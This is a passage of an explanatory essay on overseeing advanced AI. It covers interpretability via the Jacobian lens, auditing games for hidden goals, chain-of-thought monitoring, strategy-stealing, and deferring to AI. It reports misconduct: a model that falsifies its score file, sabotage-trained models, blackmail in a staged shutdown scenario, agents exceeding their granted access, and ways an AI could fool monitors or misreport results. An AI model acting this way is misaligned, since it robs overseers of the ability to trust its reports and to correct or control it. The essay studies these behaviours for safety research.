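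These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, with the fourth player improving by one puzzle. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, and Schut and colleagues say that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the gain may be luck, or practice at guessing what an engine would play.

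The players' comments are among the better evidence that they understood the ideas. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it achieved. They had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, and solved two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept did not work. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

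People can probably learn something from a superhuman system, but a study of four players and one game doesn't support much more than that. The researchers had selected concepts that seemed teachable, and nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded misleading people. Even after the lessons, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move less than half the time, so they could not have checked its play by themselves. Players can also test a chess idea by seeing whether it wins games, but overseers have no such test for most of what they have to judge.

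### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids the problem of naming by taking names from the model's own vocabulary. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The researchers measure how a tiny change in each number of an activation would change the numbers in the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts, so that what remains is the model's general tendency and not a quirk of one text. The result for each layer is a grid of numbers, *J*. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then by *W*, the grid that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token:

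word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest scores form a short list that anyone can read.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer.

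An overseer could use the lens to read things the model does not write. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. Researchers also trained another model to write subtly sabotaged code. When it answered ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers, even where the code looked unremarkable.

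The lens can also show that a model suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorts to blackmail in a staged scenario where it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. However, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is cautious about this result. He points out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, which could change its behaviour in other ways.

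The patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of a model's activity, and Anthropic found that well-practised skills mostly bypass them. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. A harmful habit that training had made equally automatic might not appear in the lens at all. The method also misses concepts that do not fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

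Claude can also partly control what appears in the lens. When researchers asked it to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. When they told it not to think about something, the word appeared less than when they asked for it, but much more than when they didn't mention it. A model trying to deceive someone reading the lens might therefore find it easier to add harmless words than to remove incriminating ones. Nobody has shown whether a more capable model could do both.

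Nanda's team tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, and reproduced the core findings but not the ones on poetry and arithmetic. He suspects those failures came from mistakes in the team's attempt or from using a weaker model. The team needed only 25 short texts, so an outside group could check a model for itself if the developer gave it access to the model's internals.

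He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting what might be wrong than for confirming it, partly because it will raise many false alarms. Suppose an AI sabotages one task in 1,000, and a suspicious word appears in 90 percent of the sabotaged tasks and 2 percent of the honest ones. In 10,000 tasks, the lens would flag nine of the ten sabotaged tasks and about 200 honest ones. Each flagged task would have only about a 4 percent chance of being sabotaged, so a flag would be far from enough to establish sabotage. But an investigator would have about 209 tasks to examine instead of 10,000, which one person could do.

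### Searching for planted goals

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues proposed testing methods like these with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. Marks and colleagues asked teams of human researchers to uncover a goal that a model had learned to keep secret. The people who set up the game know the answer, so they can tell whether the auditors have found it, which is seldom possible with a real model.

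A person can play each game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play the same game repeatedly. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When a separate process combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

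If each attempt independently has a 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 43 percent of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75 percent of the time. So if the researchers combined more than about four attempts, either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the process that combined their findings sometimes failed to select the right answer. In the second case, a person might help by recognising a good lead that the agents had found and dropped.

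The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. That matters for outside auditors, who often have neither. However, Anthropic developed its agents on the same game that it used to score them, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new game.

Later tests were less favourable to interpretability. Anthropic built AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools. Tools that looked inside the models sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that only examined the models' outward behaviour. The difficulty of auditing also depended heavily on how the models had acquired their hidden behaviours. Models that had learned them from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned them from demonstrations, and extra training to resist discovery made the task harder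 still. A misaligned AI that had learned to hide from its developers' tests would probably resemble the harder cases.

The Jacobian lens did well on a related problem. In a model with a hidden tendency to do what the flawed reward models used in its training scored highly, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". Nanda was impressed because many researchers had taken a while to find this tendency. He also warns that training a model to have a planted flaw can distort its internal processing, for example by keeping the topic active all the time. Such a model would be easier to interpret than one that developed the same flaw on its own.

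People still did several jobs in these audits. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with models and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. A third agent built tests for particular behaviours after researchers had specified them, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Anthropic did not measure how much worse the audits would have been without human reviewers, so we cannot apply the removal test here. People seem hardest to replace in an audit of a real model, where nobody has planted a flaw and someone must decide whether an odd behaviour is dangerous.

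### Reading the chain of thought

Most leading models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is easier to read than activations because it is in words, but an overseer who uses it still depends on what the AI writes.

A model's written reasoning is informative largely because the model needs it. A model can carry out only a limited number of steps while producing one token, and writing down intermediate results lets it continue from them. On a hard enough task, a model that tried to keep a harmful plan out of its written reasoning might be unable to work it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends more work on reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

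This advantage could shrink as models improve. Nanda expects larger models to do more in a single pass without writing anything down, and does not think chain-of-thought monitoring will work forever. He sees methods like the Jacobian lens as a backup, though they might also fail if future models reason in numbers that no longer correspond closely to human language. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

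Developers can also damage the chain of thought by accident. If the system that scores a model during training can see its reasoning, training may reward reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to leave out the rest. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the scoring system could see the chain of thought in 8 percent of Anthropic's training environments. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples of what the scoring system received would probably have revealed the mistake. If each sample came from a randomly chosen environment, the chance of including at least one from a faulty environment would be more than 99.9 percent. People far less capable than the model could do this check, provided that someone had told them what to look for.

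### How reliable the tools could become

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that developers urgently needed to understand their models. Developers can put filters on a model, but users find ways to trick it into giving dangerous information, and people can discover these tricks only by stumbling on them. He wrote that looking inside a model might let people block all of these tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He also noted that banks and other high-stakes users avoid AI for some purposes because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour.

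Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current approaches to produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system, whether or not they look inside it. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check the results against. Nanda also stresses that it is hard to prove deception is absent. Finding a pattern for "fraud" is some evidence of fraud, but a tool that finds no such pattern may have missed it.

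Nanda still wants developers to use these tools alongside others, such as staged opportunities to misbehave that might lead a model to reveal its intentions. He objects to treating interpretability as the only valid approach, because people tend to reach that view by holding other methods to a stricter standard. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, is probably dead. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was working on narrower problems where it could measure success.

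Amodei and Nanda both favour more research, and the results since 2025 fit Nanda's expectations better. The Jacobian lens has found things that auditors wanted to know, but it provides leads more than conclusions, and nobody has measured its false alarms well enough to justify trusting a model because the lens found nothing. Using it to decide which tasks to investigate would be much easier to justify than using it to certify a model as safe.

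Even a correct reading of a model's internals may not persuade the people who have to act on it. In a comment on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader doubted that such evidence could convince others that a model was deceptive unless the model had also done something wrong. Company leaders might well hesitate to withdraw a profitable product if the only evidence against it were the word "secretly" in a list of words drawn from its internals.

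### Dangers the AI never thinks about

A perfect reading of an AI's thoughts would still miss a danger the AI had not thought about. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) compares people to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because humans were building nearby, without anyone planning to destroy it. An AI might kill people in the same way, as a side effect of a huge project. An overseer searching its thoughts for a plan to kill people would find none, and would have to work out the project's consequences independently.

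The highest-rated reply argued that such an AI would probably have to think about people after all. People would try to detect and prevent a seizure of power, so an AI that succeeded would most likely have considered how to avoid detection. People could also keep asking the AI whether they would be happy with the results of its plan, and a false answer from a capable AI would probably be deliberate. Wentworth answered that nobody knows how to train an AI so that its answers reflect what it actually knows. He also expects that people won't know which questions to ask. If they asked whether they would be happy with a plan, the AI could honestly say yes because they would never notice the plan's worst effects.

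Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought the outcome depended on whether people could still switch the AI off. While they can, the easiest plans often fail because they would reveal the AI's aims. Something must make the AI reject those plans, which may be the thought that people would notice or a habit acquired in training for the same reason. Overseers could hope to detect either one. Shah had more sympathy for Wentworth's view if an AI was running on computers that nobody watched.

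A commenter called leogao distinguished three cases of an AI causing harm, which differ in what reading the model's thoughts could reveal. If the AI intends the harm, an overseer might find the plan. If it foresees the harm but doesn't care, the knowledge is still somewhere inside the model, and people would need a way to get it out. If it doesn't foresee the harm, the model contains no knowledge of the harm to find. Donald Hobson thought the last case unlikely for a superhuman AI, because it would be very good at predicting the effects of its actions.

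The Jacobian lens provides a little evidence for Hobson's view. When a user mentioned taking a dose of medicine without realising it was dangerous, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the lens while Claude was still reading the message, though nobody had asked about the danger. But training had taught Claude to respond to users' safety, since the same words appeared only later in a version without that training. An AI that did not care about people might have no reason to bring such a danger to mind. Wentworth's objection therefore seems strongest for large, unfamiliar projects, where overseers have to predict what the plan will do as well as check what the AI intends.

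### When a suspect AI reads the results

Interpretability produces far more results than people can read. An AI agent's record might run to 100,000 tokens, and the Jacobian lens might give a readable list for each token at 40 of the model's layers. That makes four million lists for a single record, so an AI will have to read most of them.

If that AI is itself suspect, people again depend on what an AI reports. It might describe the word "secretly" as a sign of discretion, or leave out the few lists that mattered. It could do this without any hidden aim, as the agents investigating the Hugging Face attack did when they excused an attacker's behaviour. A suspect AI that named the features of a sparse autoencoder could do more lasting damage, because every later reader would see the label "careful wording" on a feature whose passages suggested deceit.

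Some of the work needs no AI judgement, however. Once researchers have calculated *J*, applying the lens is a fixed series of multiplications, and an ordinary program can search the lists for words such as "fraud". The search would miss a model that used unexpected words, but it would report any match regardless of what an AI reader said about it. People can also read a random sample of the lists, and compare a feature's name with the passages it was based on.

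People would also have to be sure that the lens program works correctly. Nanda's team found that a coding agent could build the lens fairly well from the paper, but recommends checking the result. People could give the program a question like the one about the spider and see whether the expected word appears. That would expose an ordinary mistake, but not a program that failed only when a particular word came up. To catch that, two groups could build the lens separately from the same texts and run both versions on the same activations. The two lists of words should be nearly identical, so people could easily spot a word missing from one without understanding anything about the model.

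Both versions would still be useless if the AI could alter the recorded activations, so people would need to record them on equipment the AI cannot change.

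## Whether people with trusted AI could hold their own in a conflict

Interpretability, critics or debate might eventually give people some AI systems that they have good reason to trust. With help from those systems, the weakness of people's unaided judgement would matter less in a conflict. But people could still lose, because a misaligned AI might outperform the best experts at the tasks that would decide the conflict, such as planning, persuading, gaining resources and breaking into computers, and people would still be slower and easier to harm than the AI.

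### A person with tools

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) thinks that a superhuman AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the day, and that people often make the wrong comparison. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an illustrator of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. If each new capability also becomes available as a tool, an agent's lead over people may never grow very large. Grace argues that a smaller lead would make any loss of control slower and easier to counter, though she doesn't claim that people with tools would be better than agents.

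Grace lists three advantages an agent would still have over people with AI tools. There might be no equivalent tool, for instance if training a capable system always produced an agent. An agent also has information about the final goal at every step, which a tool that handles one step lacks. Finally, using one's own ability is smoother than operating a device. Grace expects this last advantage to matter mainly for brief tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator.

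A conflict may not leave that time. Grace concedes that agents would have substantial advantages in strategic situations that change quickly. An AI agent that takes one step per second can take 600 steps in the ten minutes a person might need to approve one. People could let their own AI act without asking, but then they would depend on it even more.

She also thinks agents have a serious disadvantage as employees because nobody can verify their values. She expected employers to often prefer people with tools when trust mattered and an agent was only slightly better. Software companies have been less cautious than she expected. By 2026, agents contributed to most changes at Bashi AI, and nobody had verified their values.

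Grace points out that some tasks have very little headroom, or room for improvement above human performance. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant forecaster probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. But she guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, and she accepts that it is large in contests, where a small lead over an opponent can be enough to win. The limits on headroom are therefore least reassuring in a conflict. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over elite debaters was clear but not overwhelming.

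Intelligence is also only one source of power. An ordinary person today can do far more than a Stone Age genius could, because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI without money, legal rights or allies would have to get them, and people could refuse to provide them.

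This argument is more convincing for one AI than for a million copies of it. A reader's comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a repost of Grace's essay on another forum, argues that the copies could work together more coherently than any company and share what they learned directly, without talking or writing. Grace guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people. They may also take powers nobody granted them, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they got internet access.

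### What chess leaves out

Another reader replied to Grace that if AI is better than a person, two AIs will beat a person with an AI. AI systems think and communicate faster, so the person becomes a "third wheel". The usual evidence is chess, where engines now seem to gain nothing from a human partner.

Even if that is true of the person's skill, the person's side won't necessarily lose. A beginner who plays every move a chess engine recommends plays as well as the engine, and should score about half the points against another copy of it without contributing any skill.

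This works only if the beginner's engine is as strong as the opponent's, gives honest advice and has time to pass on its moves. Any of these conditions could fail in a conflict. The AI that people trusted most might be weaker because it was an older model that they had studied for years. An AI adviser might also have a reason to make its user lose, which an engine does not.

Other differences from chess favour people. Chess players start with equal forces, but people would probably start a conflict with nearly all the money, data centres and legal authority. A chess player with an extra queen can beat a much better player. So the chess results are good evidence that human help will stop improving AI's performance at some tasks, but poor evidence about who would win a conflict. The outcome depends more on whether people's AI can do for them what a misaligned AI does for itself.

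### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano examined this question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that the other player could have used. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

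Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Suppose also that the people form 99 groups with 1 percent each, and that each group has AI that is aligned with it and as capable as the unaligned one. No group then has reason to expect less influence over the future than the unaligned AI will have. Each of the 100 parties should therefore expect about 1 percent of the influence, and people should expect about 99 percent in total. Christiano credits this reasoning to Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher.

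Copying an unaligned AI's strategy works best for gathering resources. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same kinds of trades for its users. People may not need to copy a harmful strategy, since a majority can stop a minority from carrying it out.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would get into that position. He worried more that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, in which case he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. By the same reasoning, people who started with 1 percent should then expect to keep only 1 percent.

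### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AI but cannot give it their own goals, building it is a good strategy only for someone who shares the goals it happens to have. People can't copy that strategy, however many resources they have.

An unaligned AI could also exploit the vulnerability of human bodies by threatening to release an engineered plague, which would harm people but not machines. Machines depend on fragile infrastructure too, so people might be able to make a similar threat in return. But an AI meant to do what its user wants has an extra weakness, because an opponent can change what the user wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that they would accept such restrictions.

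Threats can give a small party far more than its share. Suppose the party with 1 percent threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. People can't make the same threat if they care too much about the world to carry it out. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is.

Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano in the comments, thought that aligned AI might be at a disadvantage because it has to respect its user. If the user makes a mistake, an AI that accepts correction may have to go along with it, and an unaligned AI can exploit the result. An unaligned AI might also follow a long-term plan that people could not understand, so they would struggle to ask their own AI to copy it.

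Christiano replied that an aligned AI could search for good plans the same way its rival had, without having to watch the rival and copy it. Its user would tell it to make money and make sure the user stayed in control of the money, rather than telling it to start a car company. He thought the AI should act on what its user would want after reflection, which may differ from what the user says at the time.

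This makes the AI more competitive, but it could weaken the user's power to stop it. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI might resist being switched off if it decided that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want an AI to allow correction in every case, even when they would prefer otherwise on reflection. Overseers should probably insist on this, because an AI's account of what they would want on reflection is another report they may be unable to check.

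Much depends on whether a disadvantage sets people back once or slows their growth every year. Christiano gives the example of an AI that spends all its resources on influencing the future while people spend only a tenth of theirs. He expects this to give the AI a one-time advantage, which people might reduce by taxing those who save. Human slowness could be worse, because it might lower people's growth rate throughout the contest. The table starts with the AI holding 1 percent of all resources and uses invented growth rates.

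| Assumption | AI's share at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides grow by 10% a year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Both grow by 10%, but people devote only a tenth of their resources to the future | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| The AI grows by 10% and people by 9% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The AI grows by 10% and people by 5% | 1% | 9% | 51% |

The shares in the second row are of the resources devoted to the future. People can waste some resources, and even grow slightly more slowly than the AI for a long time, without losing their lead. But if they grow at half the AI's rate, a lead of 99 to 1 disappears within a century. In a fast conflict, they could lose that lead in weeks.

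Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to serve as a starting point, and that people can then study each way it might fail. Most readers who recorded a view were more doubtful. Of the 23 who gave a probability that the assumption was close enough, five put it at 50 percent or higher, and the median was 28 percent. These readers chose to answer, so they may not represent other readers, let alone experts.

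The assumption shows fairly precisely what people would need: aligned AI about as capable as the misaligned AI, a large initial share of resources, and a way to use both without approving every step. I would not treat it as a forecast.

### Supplying skill and having authority

People with trusted AI might add nothing to the planning or the fighting in a conflict, but their wishes could still determine what their AI fights for. They could be like a client who knows no law and relies on a lawyer's skill, but who decides whether to settle because the case is about what the client wants. Without these people, their AI might fight just as well, but for a result nobody had asked for.

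Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, makes this distinction for computer code. Engineers who can read 50 changes a day can read 10 percent of them if agents make 500, but only 1 percent if agents make 5,000. Gholinejad therefore wants people to check the far smaller number of decisions and rules that changes must follow, and software to check every change against them. Gholinejad also argues that predicting a decision's consequences better than any engineer does not entitle an agent to make it. Gholinejad labels this view an opinion, and the paper presents Gholinejad's own tool without measuring whether it works.

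Authority is of little use to people if the AI controls what they know. A mayor, for example, would have little say in choosing a plan if her AI left most of the workable ones off the list. To keep their authority, people need some honest information and the power to have their decisions carried out, but they don't need to be better than the AI at anything.

### Could an AI learn to stop asking?

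In a post on Google DeepMind's work on combining human and AI judgement, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will always have some part in oversight because they are the source of information about human values. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action does not match human values, however clever the AI is. But an AI that knew those values perfectly might not need to ask people, just as a lawyer who knew a client perfectly might not need to ask whether to settle.

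Charlie Steiner, who commented on the post, agreed that people are the source but not that an AI must keep consulting them. People's answers depend on the wording of the question and what they have recently read. He would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that was good enough at predicting such systems could work out the committee's verdict before acting. If the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet. He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

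Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They accepted that people could do less once an evaluation had shown the predictions to be accurate, but said that the evaluation itself would need some human input, and that more would be needed later because values change. They also pointed out that an AI might predict people's values perfectly and still deceive them.

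People could test the predictions by holding some randomly chosen meetings anyway and comparing the verdicts with predictions the AI had sealed beforehand. A long run of correct predictions would still reveal little about unprecedented decisions, which are probably the ones that matter most. The test would also measure only whether the AI knew what people wanted, not whether it would act on that knowledge once the meetings stopped.

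Steiner's argument is fairly strong if people contribute only information, since an AI could in principle acquire all of it, but it is weaker if they also contribute authority. Even if a pollster could predict every election perfectly, voting would still matter because it lets people remove a government that ignores the polls.

### Directing work that nobody understands

*What Success Might Look Like* gives a hypothetical example of how people might keep that authority over an AI that is better than them at nearly everything. Alice runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, does research she can't follow. Each night a copy of SuperMind called Bob studies the latest work and builds models and demonstrations to explain it to her. In the morning she questions him for a few hours, they agree on which main decisions she has to make, and she thinks about them over lunch.

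She doesn't need to know how the AI does something, only how it will affect the parts of the world she understands. For example, she couldn't explain the equipment in the underground data centre her company is building, but she can still ask what it is for and how it will affect people. The post compares her to a consumer who can't make a product but can often tell when it doesn't work. This comparison is reasonable for products whose faults appear quickly, but less so for a product whose faults appear only after 20 years.

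Another employee, Charlie, questions the AIs and gives them feedback. He could not catch an AI that was trying to deceive him, and in the post that job falls to other AIs, some of them from a different company. Charlie's job is to keep the AIs' values in line with what people actually approve of as the world changes.

If Alice stopped paying attention, her company's AIs would do everything well for a long time. But if everyone in her position did the same, the whole system would probably fail eventually, according to the post. Removing one person might therefore make no measurable difference even though removing all of them would be disastrous, much as one vote rarely decides an election. The removal test can miss this kind of human contribution if it removes only one person at a time.

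The story describes a goal and assumes that people have already solved the main technical and political problems. AI controls nearly all the information people receive, so premise 1 of the argument is true in Alice's world. People keep control because premise 2 is false there. If Bob became misaligned and other AIs failed to notice, Alice's mornings would feel the same to her.

### Who expects people to lose, and who doesn't

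Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect people to lose. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't choose the goals AI systems acquire in training, so a superhuman AI would probably have goals incompatible with human survival, and that it would win. They compare this prediction to one about chess, where one can expect a top engine to beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. They want governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

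They accept the argument's conclusion but hardly need its first two premises, since they expect a superhuman AI to win even if it never captures people's advisers. They would object to Christiano's starting point because they think nobody knows how to build an aligned AI capable enough to fight on people's side. Their chess comparison is strongest if people play without an engine, or with a much weaker one.

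The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has to change the world. People can use AI tools to help limit that power through restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They therefore accept much of premise 1 but doubt that an AI would capture enough of people's tools for premise 2 to hold. They also doubt that AI will leave people far behind at the tasks that matter, which weakens premise 3.

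The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts somewhat against this, though donating was only a very mild sacrifice. OpenAI's agents also got around limits on their access. But Hugging Face used AI to detect the agents' attack and then shut them out, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. None of those agents was superhuman at nearly everything, so the attack can't show what would happen with one that was.

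Grace is somewhere between the two. She thinks the danger is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. She mainly disputes the comparison in premise 3, because people may always have tools of their own when they face an AI. Christiano accepts that people without AI would be too weak. His argument depends on premise 2 being false for enough of the AI people use.

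### Handing over supervision

Some researchers would have AI take over most of the supervision once it has earned enough trust. *AI for AI safety* describes a broader strategy of using future AI labour to make AI safe without people first making radical progress on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment has to come first, because an AI good enough to solve it would already be dangerous if it was misaligned.

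Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* takes the idea furthest. It defines deferring as letting AI do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that refusing to defer becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AI improves, and that people will eventually be unable to control the most capable systems anyway. If a careful company were three months ahead of a reckless rival and needed safety research that would take people 50 years, AI would have to do the research 200 times as fast to finish before the rival caught up. That would leave people little time to check the results.

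Redwood Research thinks people should defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than it needs to be to automate safety research and strategy. A less capable AI is probably easier to test. These researchers accept premises 1 and 3 and plan to rely on AI, so their plan depends almost entirely on showing in advance that the AI is not misaligned.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a developer might argue that an AI is safe. The first three are that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong enough controls would prevent one, and that the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The last is deference, which means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers, and it becomes relevant if AI grows much more powerful. It is difficult to establish that the advisers are credible without asking them.

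People need tests that a scheming AI is likely to fail, because a good record on ordinary tasks is not enough to show that an AI can be trusted. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* gives the example of an AI that plans to do every six-month task safely and to betray people only when they let it build its successor. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has such a plan. It will pass every ordinary test whether it has the plan or not, so even 1,000 successes leave the chance at 20 percent. If a different test would expose half of the AIs with such a plan and never flag an honest one, passing it lowers the chance to 11 percent.

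The post suggests that the AI's reasoning about when to betray people might be detectable, and regards detecting or preventing such reasoning as the main problem to solve. Developers could test their methods on models deliberately trained to scheme, but a schemer that arose by accident might be harder to find. Nanda gave a similar warning about planted flaws.

Developers would also need evidence that the AI had good judgement, because an honest AI could still choose a bad strategy. They could test its advice on past decisions whose results it had not seen, or on research questions that people had answered but not published. The AI would also need good judgement about how to handle a much more capable successor, but those questions have no known answers to check its advice against.

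It is also unclear how much authority people should hand over along with the work. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the best future may be one in which AI makes most high-stakes moral decisions, and that people should worry mainly about the wrong kind of handover. This would be like a client letting a lawyer decide what the case is for, as well as how to argue it. Gholinejad would leave those decisions to people however capable the AI became. In *What Success Might Look Like*, people also keep those decisions, and they can make the AI stop doing something even when it is convinced they want it.

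A company could try to hand over the work to an AI and keep the right to take it back. But if Redwood Research is right that people will eventually be unable to control the most capable systems, the company could use that right only if the AI let it.
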